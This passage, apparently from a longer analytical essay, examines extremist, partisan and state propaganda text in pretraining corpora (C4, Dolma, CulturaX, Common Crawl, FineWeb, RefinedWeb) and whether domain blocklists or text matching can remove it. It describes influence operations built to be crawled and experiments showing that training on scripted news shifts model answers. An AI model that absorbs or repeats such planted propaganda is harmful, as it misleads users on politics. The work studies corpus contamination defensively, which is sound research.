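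*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which analysed ten large corpora, found that no website supplied as much as 0.05% of the pages in C4. But concentration differs a lot between corpora, even closely related ones. In the English part of mC4, C4's larger multilingual successor, google.com supplied more than 5% of the documents.

If extremist text were spread across websites in the same way as C4's text in general, blocking the 1,000 largest domains would remove about 8% of it, along with 8% of everything else. Blocking a list of extremist sites could work much better, because some websites publish little besides extremist text. The Post's ranking can't show how much better, because it orders websites by the total amount of text they supplied. A notorious site's rank shows roughly how much text it supplied, but not what proportion of the extremist text came from it.

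The reporters also found that the results of simple searches for offensive material are hard to interpret. They got 72,000 results for the word "swastika" in C4, but the word appears in histories of the Second World War as well as on neo-Nazi forums. They spent days checking domain names that contained slurs, obscenities or references to pornography, and found that many were real sources in the corpus.

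The analytics firm Similarweb could not classify about a third of the domains, often because they had gone offline. Corpora often include snapshots that are many years old, so a blocklist compiled from websites that exist today would miss any extremist site that closed after Common Crawl had copied it.

C4's builders tried to exclude offensive material by blocking words instead of websites, dropping every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were unusually long. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Extremist essays that avoid the listed words would still pass the filter.

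### Why earlier audits found far more hate speech

Nikolaev and Mattheis's estimate of 1 in 2,000 for Dolma looks surprisingly low next to an early audit of Common Crawl. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in a snapshot from late 2020, which gave them 5.8 million English pages. They ran three hate-speech detectors: a neural network trained on social media posts, a simpler statistical model, and a count of terms from a list of hateful expressions. These flagged 5.24%, 4.02% and 6.38% of the pages respectively, which is 80 to 130 times the Dolma estimate.

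Dolma's filters probably explain some of this gap, since Luccioni and Viviano studied pages from the raw crawl. The counting method also matters a great deal. Their term-counting detector flagged pages with at least three hateful terms. Requiring only one would have raised the rate from 6.38% to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. The neural network also flagged many pornographic pages that described violence against particular ethnic groups. These pages may well be hateful, but Nikolaev and Mattheis were looking for political extremism and had an expert check a sample of what their models found.

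The figures are closer when the category is narrower. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to sort web pages by type of harm and classed 0.24% of Common Crawl pages as ideologically harmful, about five times the rate estimated for Dolma.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a general quality filter, which did little to reduce the share of hate speech. The filter used a language model trained on good text such as Wikipedia, and rated pages higher when their wording was easier for the model to predict. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 1.36% of the whole sample but 0.42% of the top-rated third. The share that the neural network flagged as hateful rose slightly, from 5.24% in the whole sample to 5.77% in the top third, while the statistical model's share fell from 4.02% to 3.47%.

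Luccioni and Viviano found that hateful pages are common in raw web text, but they didn't report how those pages were distributed across websites. We therefore can't tell from their audit whether filtering out a list of sites could fix the problem.

### Political text in a larger sample

Ordinary political writing isn't harmful, but researchers have studied its sources in a much larger sample. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, the newer corpus behind Olmo 3. Two language models classified about 6% of them as politically leaning, with 3.84% leaning left and 2.17% leaning right.

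Ceron and colleagues then looked for documents from 94 of the most visited US news outlets. Outlets they classed as left-leaning supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3, and right-leaning outlets supplied 0.20%. Even if every document took a political side, the 94 outlets would account for only about a fifth of the partisan text. The same calculation for RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages, gives at most about a third.

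These limits apply to 94 popular outlets, and the 94 domains with the most partisan documents could hold more. Still, blocking the best-known publishers of political writing would leave most of it in both corpora. Some of what remained could be the same outlets' articles, republished on other websites.

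## CulturaX: Chinese state-scripted news copied across the web

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department is a real example of the propaganda office imagined earlier, whose articles a thousand websites repost. It orders newspapers to print certain articles, and wording from these articles also appears on websites with no obvious link to the state. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for this wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus. They found it in 3.1 million documents, only about 12% of which came from known government or news websites.

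### How the scripts spread

Scripted articles come from state outlets such as the news agency Xinhua, and the Publicity Department usually orders newspapers to print them, according to *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief from Stanford SCCEI. Four of the same researchers had identified these articles for an earlier paper, *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), by looking for near-identical articles that at least 10 of 46 newspapers printed on the same day. Ordinary shared content, such as weather reports, rarely appears in so many newspapers at once. The researchers also checked their method against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

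Scripted articles rose from 6.7% of party newspapers' front-page articles in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021, and papers increasingly printed the scripts word for word. The scripts also reached the web directly, making up about a tenth of the homepage headlines on Sina.com, a popular news portal, between 2012 and 2019.

Chinese law gives websites a reason to copy from approved outlets. Reuters' *China updates official news sources list to tighten information oversight* (2021) reported that online services could reprint news only from 1,358 listed sources. The list had grown to 1,456 by 2025, according to the China Media Project. The rule limits whose news can legally spread, but copies of that news can still end up on many websites.

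### Matching documents by their wording

CulturaX contains 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, and its builders had already filtered it by web address and removed duplicates, according to *CulturaX* (2023). Its text comes from two earlier collections based on Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two sets of articles:

- 530,694 scripted newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022.
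- 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users officially approved content.

About 622,000 articles remained after the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the data. They called both sets "state-coordinated media".

They measured how many five-word sequences each pair of documents shared, using a score called cosine similarity. If no sequence repeats within a document, the score is

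c = m / √(a × b)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *m* is the number they share. The researchers counted a pair as a match if *c* was at least 0.2. Two articles of equal length reach this threshold if they share a fifth of their sequences. A 1,000-word script copied in full reaches it even on a page of about 25,000 words. The test therefore finds partial copies that deduplication would almost never catch.

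Two research assistants read a sample of the pairs to judge whether one text had copied from the other, or both from a third. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both percentages rose at higher scores. Even if every match had scored in this lowest range, about 450,000 of the 3.1 million would be false by the stricter assistant's judgements.

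The 3.1 million matches made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The text from which a model learns about Chinese politics in CulturaX therefore contains much more of this wording than the overall rate suggests.

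About 41 times as many documents matched state-coordinated wording as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. But this comparison counts state-coordinated wording on any website and Wikipedia's text only on its own. Waight and colleagues also searched for Wikipedia's text on all websites and found it in 0.13% of the documents. By this fairer comparison, state-coordinated text still appeared in about 12 times as many documents.

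### What blocking government and news sites would leave

To trace the matches, Waight and colleagues searched the documents' web addresses for Chinese government domains and for 3,383 news websites from a commercial media database. These sites supplied 12.2% of the matches and 7.64% of all Chinese documents. Most matches, even among those with political keywords, came from other sites.

By these percentages, a blocklist of these sites would work poorly on the whole Chinese part of CulturaX. It would remove only about 380,000 of the 3.1 million matches, along with 14.1 million documents that didn't match, or about 37 for every match removed. Matches would fall only from 1.64% to 1.56% of the corpus.

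These totals are approximate. The researchers left two of CulturaX's collections out of the percentages because those had missing or faulty web addresses. They also think they probably missed some government and news sites. The list of news sites excluded universities, for example, many of which the state runs. A more complete list of state-linked sites could catch more, but would also remove more unrelated text.

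Blocking the worst hosts individually would achieve even less. The supplementary information lists the ten with the most matches, shown here by type:

| Type of host | Hosts | Matched documents |
|---|---|---|
| News sites owned by the party or the government | 4 | 10,734 |
| The central government's website | 1 | 2,167 |
| The website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 1 | 1,933 |
| The news site of Sohu, an internet company | 1 | 1,498 |
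| A biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction | 3 | 5,061 |

Together they held 21,393 matches, so R(10) is about 0.7%. If half of all the matches had no usable address, R(10) would still be below 1.5%.

The tenth host held 1,498 matches, so no host below it held more. If the counts are complete, blocking any 1,000 hosts would remove at most about 48% of the matches, and removing 90% would require blocking at least 1,860 hosts. Blocking would probably be much less effective than these limits allow, because they assume that every blocked host below the tenth held as many matches as the tenth. But the limits apply to individual hosts, and a blocklist could cover thousands of government sites with the single entry gov.cn. The limits would also be looser if some addresses are missing.

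Blocking Sohu's news site would remove mostly unrelated text. The site supplied 79,821 documents to the corpus, and only 1.9% of them matched, close to the average for all Chinese documents. Like the archive of leaked chats in Dolma, the three commercial hosts probably wouldn't be on anyone's blocklist. Waight and colleagues don't explain why these companies' websites held so much of the text.

### Reprints and standard phrases

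Most matches were not complete reprints. When the research assistants compared the subjects of each pair of documents, their most common answer was that one or both had no central subject, usually because the CulturaX page combined several unrelated pieces of text.

Waight and colleagues think the wording enters the corpus in two ways. Common Crawl collects pages from outlets that must carry the scripts. More commonly, they think, standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet. Someone reporting on a local meeting may use the approved description of a policy without copying any particular article. Censorship also encourages people to use official wording even when nobody has sent them a script.

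Because of the second process, the 3.1 million matches are weaker evidence that the material comes from a few producers than they seem. A central office may have written the phrases, but many other people wrote the documents that contain them. We also can't tell from a match who copied from whom.

The Chinese state also didn't need to create the host websites, whereas the pro-Russian Pravda network creates its own. State outlets' articles are often free to read, while many independent news organisations charge for access and some are suing to keep their work out of AI training data. Waight and colleagues suggest that this gives state text an advantage in web corpora.

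### Filtering by text instead of by website

A developer could use the researchers' text-matching method as a filter. It would find the 2.7 million matches that the blocklist misses, and would remove 3.1 million documents in total, compared with 14.5 million for the blocklist. But this comparison favours text matching, because the same method defines which documents count as state-coordinated.

The filter would also need a good collection of known scripts. The newspaper articles end in 2022, so the filter would detect later articles only where they reused older wording. Like deduplication, it would miss translations and thorough paraphrases. It would also miss articles that make the government's case in new wording, and it could remove a critical essay that quotes an official speech at length.

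Waight and colleagues also searched for text from 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 transcripts of state television's evening news. To save computation, they searched only a 5% sample of CulturaX, and they found a higher match rate than for the scripted articles. Much of this additional material is ordinary news, so removing it would also remove a lot of useful information.

Some of the scripts include useful facts, such as coronavirus case counts and, in one from 2015, a cut in interest rates. Deleting every match would remove these facts along with the political messages. It could also remove up to a quarter of the documents on some political subjects, leaving a model less Chinese text about them to learn from.

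A developer could instead delete only the matching passages, much as Olmo 3's builders removed repeated passages from their corpus. That would keep the unrelated parts of pages that combine several texts. Waight and colleagues showed that text matching can find the material, but they didn't test any of these filters, so their study doesn't show how a model trained without the material would behave.

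### Evidence that commercial models trained on the text

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised state-coordinated wording. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words most characteristic of the state-coordinated articles, and about as many characteristic of other documents in CulturaX. They gave each model the first half of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was close enough to the real ending.

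The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A stricter definition of a close match roughly halved the rate for state-coordinated phrases.

A model might also complete an official slogan correctly because the ending is easy to guess from the first half. The researchers checked how the opening words of each phrase continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6.5% of the state-coordinated openings always continued the same way, compared with 44% of the others. State-coordinated phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes this explanation less likely.

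The comparison with ordinary phrases is less convincing. Waight and colleagues' examples of memorised ordinary phrases are mostly website disclaimers and copyright notices. Developers often try to filter out such repeated text, which could lower the models' score on it. The comparison therefore can't show whether state-coordinated text is overrepresented in the models' training data.

In a second test, the researchers used longer, three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models reproduced the second half of 37 different passages, or about 0.6%. That share is small, but the passages were chosen at random, and the long reproductions are good evidence that the models had trained on copies of the articles. The test doesn't show which websites the copies came from.

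### Training a model on more scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, chosen to have similar subjects, dates and lengths. They trained a third on general Chinese text from CulturaX, after removing documents resembling state-coordinated media. They then trained each version in the same way to follow instructions, mostly in English.

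The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the original model, given the same instruction training. After 6,400 training examples, the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example contained at most 512 tokens, for a total of no more than about 3.3 million.

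Unscripted news and general Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The original model and the version trained on general text answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on unscripted news answered no but described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

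The general text still shifted the model towards the government, even though the researchers had removed matching documents from it using a stricter threshold than the one for counting matches. Filtering out state-coordinated text might therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it. The remaining text could still reflect censorship or state influence that the matching missed, or Chinese writers could generally be more favourable to China.

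The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share written characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. Using Chinese instead of English instructions in the final training stage weakened the effect, which suggests that later training can offset some of it.

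However, the experiment was very different from ordinary pretraining. The model saw scripted news at the end of training, with no other material mixed in, and models tend to retain recent training text better. In CulturaX, matches made up less than 2% of the Chinese documents. The figure of almost 80% is how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. So the experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much the scripted documents in a normal corpus change them.

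### Answers in Chinese and other languages

If commercial models learn from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants rated the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers found a similar pattern in four commercial models when GPT-4o or Claude Opus judged the answers, and again when they used questions from real users.

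The difference between languages could have other causes. Chinese text might be more favourable to China even without state control, and developers might train models to answer differently in different languages. The experiment with Llama makes state influence a more plausible cause, because scripted news had a stronger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects. But it can't show what caused the difference in any particular commercial model.

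The last study compared 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. When a country had less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe its government more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern held with several measures of press freedom, but it was weaker for questions about individual leaders. This is a correlation, so another difference between the countries could explain it.

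Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results. They think their match rate for CulturaX is an underestimate, because they searched for only some of the text that the Chinese state influences directly and almost none of what it influences indirectly. They also don't know how closely CulturaX resembles the data used to train commercial models. Most of their tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but they report replicating the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication.

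## Common Crawl and the Pravda network: propaganda sites built to be crawled

Most of the state-scripted wording in CulturaX was on websites that nobody would think to put on a blocklist. The pro-Russian Pravda network should be far easier to exclude, because investigators have linked it to a particular company, and researchers track its websites and count its new articles every day. If blocking a few sources can keep any propaganda out of a corpus, it should keep out this network's articles.

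*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, a research company in Finland that tracks the network, had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026. The network was adding about 18,000 articles a day. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign influence operations, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

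The network's output is concentrated on a few hosts. The main English-language site has 2.4 million articles, and the Spanish, French, German and US editions have between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. Together these five hold 37% to 45% of the total, and a blocklist with 88 entries would cover the whole network. The list could be even shorter because, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025), the operators use one central domain with dozens of subdomains.

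### Reposts in 47 languages

*Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes sites that appear to be fully automated. They repost and translate material from Russian news outlets, social media and the messaging service Telegram, and publish no original articles. DFRLab thinks one purpose is to get round sanctions on Russian outlets.

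The five news organisations that the network's articles mention most are TASS (136,000 articles), RIA Novosti (99,000), Lenta (89,000), Komsomolskaya Pravda (59,000) and RT (54,000), according to DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*. The network had published about 3.7 million articles by then, so at most 12% of them mentioned any of these five. Telegram channels are the network's main source, according to ISD.

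The Pravda sites therefore host and reshare material produced elsewhere. They resemble a bridge community on the open web, where a crawler can collect its reshares. They copy Telegram posts, which a crawler might otherwise miss, onto ordinary web pages. They also translate the posts, and deduplication doesn't match translations, so one report could add documents in many languages. Blocking the 88 sites would remove all these copies but leave the original articles on the websites of TASS, RIA Novosti and RT.

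### From 37 pages to about 40,000

In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt file and its sitemap. In a robots.txt file, a "user-agent" line identifies a crawler, and "disallow" lines list the addresses it should avoid, though crawlers can ignore these rules. Another line can point to the sitemap, so that a crawler doesn't have to find the site's pages link by link. DFRLab also suggests that the crawler began to rate the domain more highly in November 2024, which would fit Common Crawl's practice of ranking sites by their incoming links.

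These settings make the site easy to crawl, but they're weak evidence for DFRLab's view that its operators were trying to influence AI training. Many ordinary websites publish sitemaps to help search engines find their pages, and most misinformation sites don't block AI crawlers in their robots.txt files.

Common Crawl has still collected only a small part of the English-language site. The network had published about two thirds of its current total by the end of 2025. If the English-language site grew at the same rate, it had about 1.6 million articles by then, and Common Crawl had archived about 2.5% of them. Even if all 40,000 archived articles were in one snapshot of 2.1 billion pages, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

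DFRLab nevertheless concluded that the material "will almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone can't support this. The Pravda pages could make up a much larger share of the text on a narrow subject, such as one village in eastern Ukraine, and a few hundred documents can sometimes change a model's behaviour. But DFRLab didn't measure the network's share of the text on any subject or train a model on the pages.

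Openly state-run outlets supply far more text than the Pravda network. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb for state media websites and found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian outlets. That is about 200 times the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

Some of this gap comes from repeat captures, since FineWeb's builders removed duplicates only within each snapshot. Across all countries, Li and colleagues found 79 million English-language pages at 21 million addresses, or nearly four captures per address. If the Russian pages repeat at the same rate, there are about 2.2 million distinct ones, still more than 50 times the Pravda count. The comparison is rough because FineWeb covers 2013 to mid-2025 and its builders had filtered it, while DFRLab searched the raw crawl. Even so, a developer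 worried about Russian state messaging in English would probably remove much more of it by blocking the official outlets than by blocking the Pravda sites.

### What a model could recite

DFRLab also tested whether propaganda in Common Crawl had reached a trained model. The lab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that hadn't been trained as a chatbot. Researchers gave it the opening of a known text and checked whether it continued with the original wording.

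| Material | What Common Crawl had archived | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 RT article about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Nearly word for word |
| RRN, a website run by Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge websites | Pages with no article text | Nothing reproduced |
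| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, of a kind that Glassbridge sites host | Readable text | Nearly word for word |

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites present state media content under other names. Most of their pages use JavaScript to load the article text. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saves these pages without the text. DFRLab checked several archived pages and found no article text in any. The press releases on these sites don't depend on JavaScript, so the crawler could read them. The operators could redesign the pages to make their other articles readable too.

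The Pravda network isn't in the table because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The tests therefore provide no evidence about whether any model has learned from Pravda pages.

When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage nearly word for word, it almost certainly trained on that text, but this doesn't show which website the text came from. The press release was also available from a commercial distribution service. The Alliance for Securing Democracy at the German Marshall Fund (ASD at GMF, 2024) searched for copies of more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023 and found roughly 400 other domains that had republished RT's text. Llama could have learned the RT article from one or more of these sites.

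DFRLab thinks Llama could recite the RT article because Common Crawl had archived it so often. That is plausible, since models reproduce repeated passages far more often than unique ones, but one article isn't enough to show it. A better test would compare many RT articles archived once with many archived 17 times.

A failed test is much weaker evidence, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. In Waight and colleagues' test, five models together reproduced about 0.6% of the passages from widely printed Chinese state news. If Llama had trained on the RRN pages and could reproduce the same proportion, a test of 20 articles would still find nothing 89% of the time. DFRLab would have to test about 500 articles to have a 95% chance of finding one that Llama could reproduce, and it doesn't report how many it tested.

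DFRLab concluded from the RRN result that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. This is true, because Meta filters and deduplicates its data, but the test can't show that Meta removed these particular pages. A completion test also can't show how a model would answer questions about the subject. A model may recite RT's article when given the opening sentence and still reject the claim when a user asks whether the laboratories exist.

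### Chatbots that search the live web

Most published figures on the network's influence come from tests of chatbots that can search the web while they answer, and they vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) put the rate at about 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. But Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), a summary of their paper in *PNAS*, reported that fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Chatbots also did well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions about recent false narratives from Russia, China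 and Iran. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI chose "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites write about and mainstream outlets don't, so a search may find only the Russian version. Greene and Shapiro also included questions based on ordinary news about Ukraine, for which the rate was even lower. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim and then challenged it, and Claude presented the claim as true in only 28% of the answers that repeated it.

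None of these rates measures what models learned in pretraining. When GDI asked about a Ukrainian village that Russia claimed to have captured in July 2026, Claude cited Russian state media reports from that month. A model can find such reports through search even if its training data ends long before. A developer can remove a website from a chatbot's search results at any time, but must block it before training starts to keep it out of the training data.

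However, removing websites from search results doesn't necessarily change the answers. When GDI removed a list of 191 sites from Claude's search results, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number in which Claude agreed with the false claims fell only from 13 to 10, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

The Pravda network also seems to supply only a small part of the Russian material that chatbots find. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. The network accounted for 1% of citations to sources that hostile states own or influence. Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated, much as they do in FineWeb.

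### Reputable sites are shutting crawlers out

The Pravda site allows crawlers, while many news publishers now block them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026; first released in October 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. The study looked for rules that block any of 63 AI-related crawlers from the whole site.

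Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one of these crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, matters most for public training corpora. By May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites excluded it, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If all the sites were the same size and misinformation sites supplied 5% of the news text before any site excluded CCBot, these exclusions would raise their share to about 9%, because the crawl would lose almost half of its reputable news but little of its misinformation.

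This example assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't test. Some sites also refuse AI crawlers' requests regardless of what their robots.txt files allow. About a quarter of each group refused requests identified as coming from Anthropic's ClaudeBot, so the groups may differ less in practice than in their robots.txt files. The effect on a finished corpus also depends on when its pages were collected, because a corpus that pools snapshots since 2013 still contains pages that reputable sites published before they blocked the crawler.

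Li and colleagues found a similar change in FineWeb's state media pages. They divided the outlets into those with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and those under state control, such as RT. The last two rows of the table show each group's share of all English-language pages, calculated by multiplying Li and colleagues' figures.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media's share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
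| Controlled outlets' share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets' share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets' share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the corpus barely changed, while independent outlets almost disappeared from it. The sharpest drop came in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of web crawling.

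Part of the change comes from the labels. Li and colleagues applied 2025 classifications to every year, so the US agency that runs Voice of America counts as controlled throughout, although it was classed as independent until 2024. With 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%. "Controlled" doesn't mean false or harmful, since the category includes Al Jazeera and much routine news.

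So the mix of news text can get worse even if propagandists publish nothing new. Removing the controlled outlets with a blocklist can't restore the independent reporting that would have given a model another account of the same events.

### Would a list of domains hold?

The operators have changed domains several times. According to the encyclopedia article *Pravda network*, VIGINUM traced 147 sites to a first group that emerged in 2013, 41 to a second in 2022 and 5 to a third in June 2023. The operators added 31 more in one week of March 2024, a month after VIGINUM's report, so a blocklist copied from that report would have missed all 31. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* found that new domains appeared especially around elections.

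More recently, the operators have relied on subdomains. CheckFirst counted 140 in late 2024 and early 2025, aimed at more than 83 countries. Subdomains are easier to block, because a filter that blocks the central domain also catches any added later. But the operators could move to new domains again, and a developer who pools old snapshots needs to block the inactive sites as well as the 88 current ones.

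Other operations plan to build new sites. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Bloomberg investigation, describes internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The company planned reference sites resembling Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, to influence search engines and chatbots. It created at least three of these sites, but their hosting provider later blocked them.

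A careless list can also block the wrong sites. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl data from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and reported almost 2 million documents for 2024 alone. Brandizzi had first searched for any address containing "pravda", which means "truth" in several Slavic languages. About two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known, unrelated newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Many of the documents also predate the operators' use of that name for their sites.

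Brandizzi's total therefore probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. In Brandizzi's analysis, only about 2.68% of the documents qualified as "hardcore propaganda". A filter that blocked every address containing "pravda" would remove Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news site that reports critically on the Russian government.

Even an accurate blocklist of Pravda sites would miss republished text and citations on other websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 919 sites outside the network that had linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. Writers treated the Pravda article as credible on 81% of these pages and explained that it came from a Russian influence operation on only 3%. The linking sites included Politico, Forbes and The Atlantic, which developers are unlikely to block as propaganda.

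DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 Wikipedia links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Almost half were in the Russian edition and 133 in the English one. Many pointed to crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest sites.

A blocklist removes the Pravda pages however many the crawler collects, so it cancels the effect of any boost these links give the network's rank in Common Crawl. But it doesn't remove any claims that journalists or Wikipedia editors repeated from those pages. The link counts don't show how often this happened or how many of the claims were false. Some of the cited articles may report accurate facts, such as the date of an appointment.

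*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The developers excluded the Pravda sites, outlets under EU sanctions and other domains on lists of disinformation sources, but they still found Russian-language text with anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data.

They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond propaganda outlets because Russian law punishes people who publicly oppose the war or depart from the state's position on LGBT rights. Ordinary Russian websites therefore tend to give only the official view on these subjects.

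Removing whole topics also discards Russian-language writing by opponents of the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural and social nuance from sources such as forums. They didn't train a comparison model without the filters or test the finished model for political bias, so it isn't clear how much the blocklist or the topic filter changed its answers.

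## RefinedWeb and its successors: blocking websites compared with classifying documents

Tilde's developers used lists of disinformation sources because they were worried about propaganda. Many corpus builders start from a more general blocklist, which schools use to keep pupils off unsuitable websites. RefinedWeb's builders adapted this blocklist in 2023 for Falcon, a family of open models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and several later corpora follow their method.

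RefinedWeb's builders filtered harmful content by web address alone. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* explains that they did this because classifiers that read the text tend to remove too much content from minorities, and word lists like C4's also remove medical and legal pages.

### A list made for schools

The blocklist, called UT1, comes from a university in Toulouse. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes it as a collection of themed lists that people and automated programs extend and one maintainer updates two or three times a week. Its adult section had about 3.7 million entries then. RefinedWeb's builders counted more than 4.5 million a year later, so a copy of the list goes out of date quickly.

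They selected ten of its categories, which gave them about 4.6 million entries. The table combines the two gambling categories.

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Adult websites | 4,516,478 |
| Phishing and malware | 42,445 |
| Dating | 3,829 |
| Gambling | 1,434 |
| File hosting | 909 |
| Attacks that overload websites | 421 |
| Hate and racism | 390 |
| Online chat | 244 |
| Websites with some adult content | 153 |

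Adult websites make up 99% of the entries, while hate and racism account for fewer than one in 10,000. None of the chosen categories covers state propaganda or hazardous technical knowledge.

### What the list removes

The RefinedWeb team tested the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They then inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages, at most about 1,500 entries. Fewer than 100 were harmless sites, such as blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, but these accounted for a significant part of the matches.

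RefinedWeb took these sites off its blocklist. The corrected list therefore removes less than 0.73% of pages, and it lets through adult blogs hosted on those sites.

A second filter can catch some of those blogs by looking for suspicious words in each address:

- Unmistakably pornographic terms ban an address wherever they appear, even inside a longer string.
- Words such as "porn" ban it only when they stand alone.
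- Milder words such as "sex" and "webcam" ban it only if there are at least two of them.

The builders chose the words by hand, partly by looking at pages that a toxicity classifier had scored as extreme. They left out fragments that occur in harmless words, such as the first syllables of "Massachusetts". An extremist essay with an ordinary web address passes both filters.

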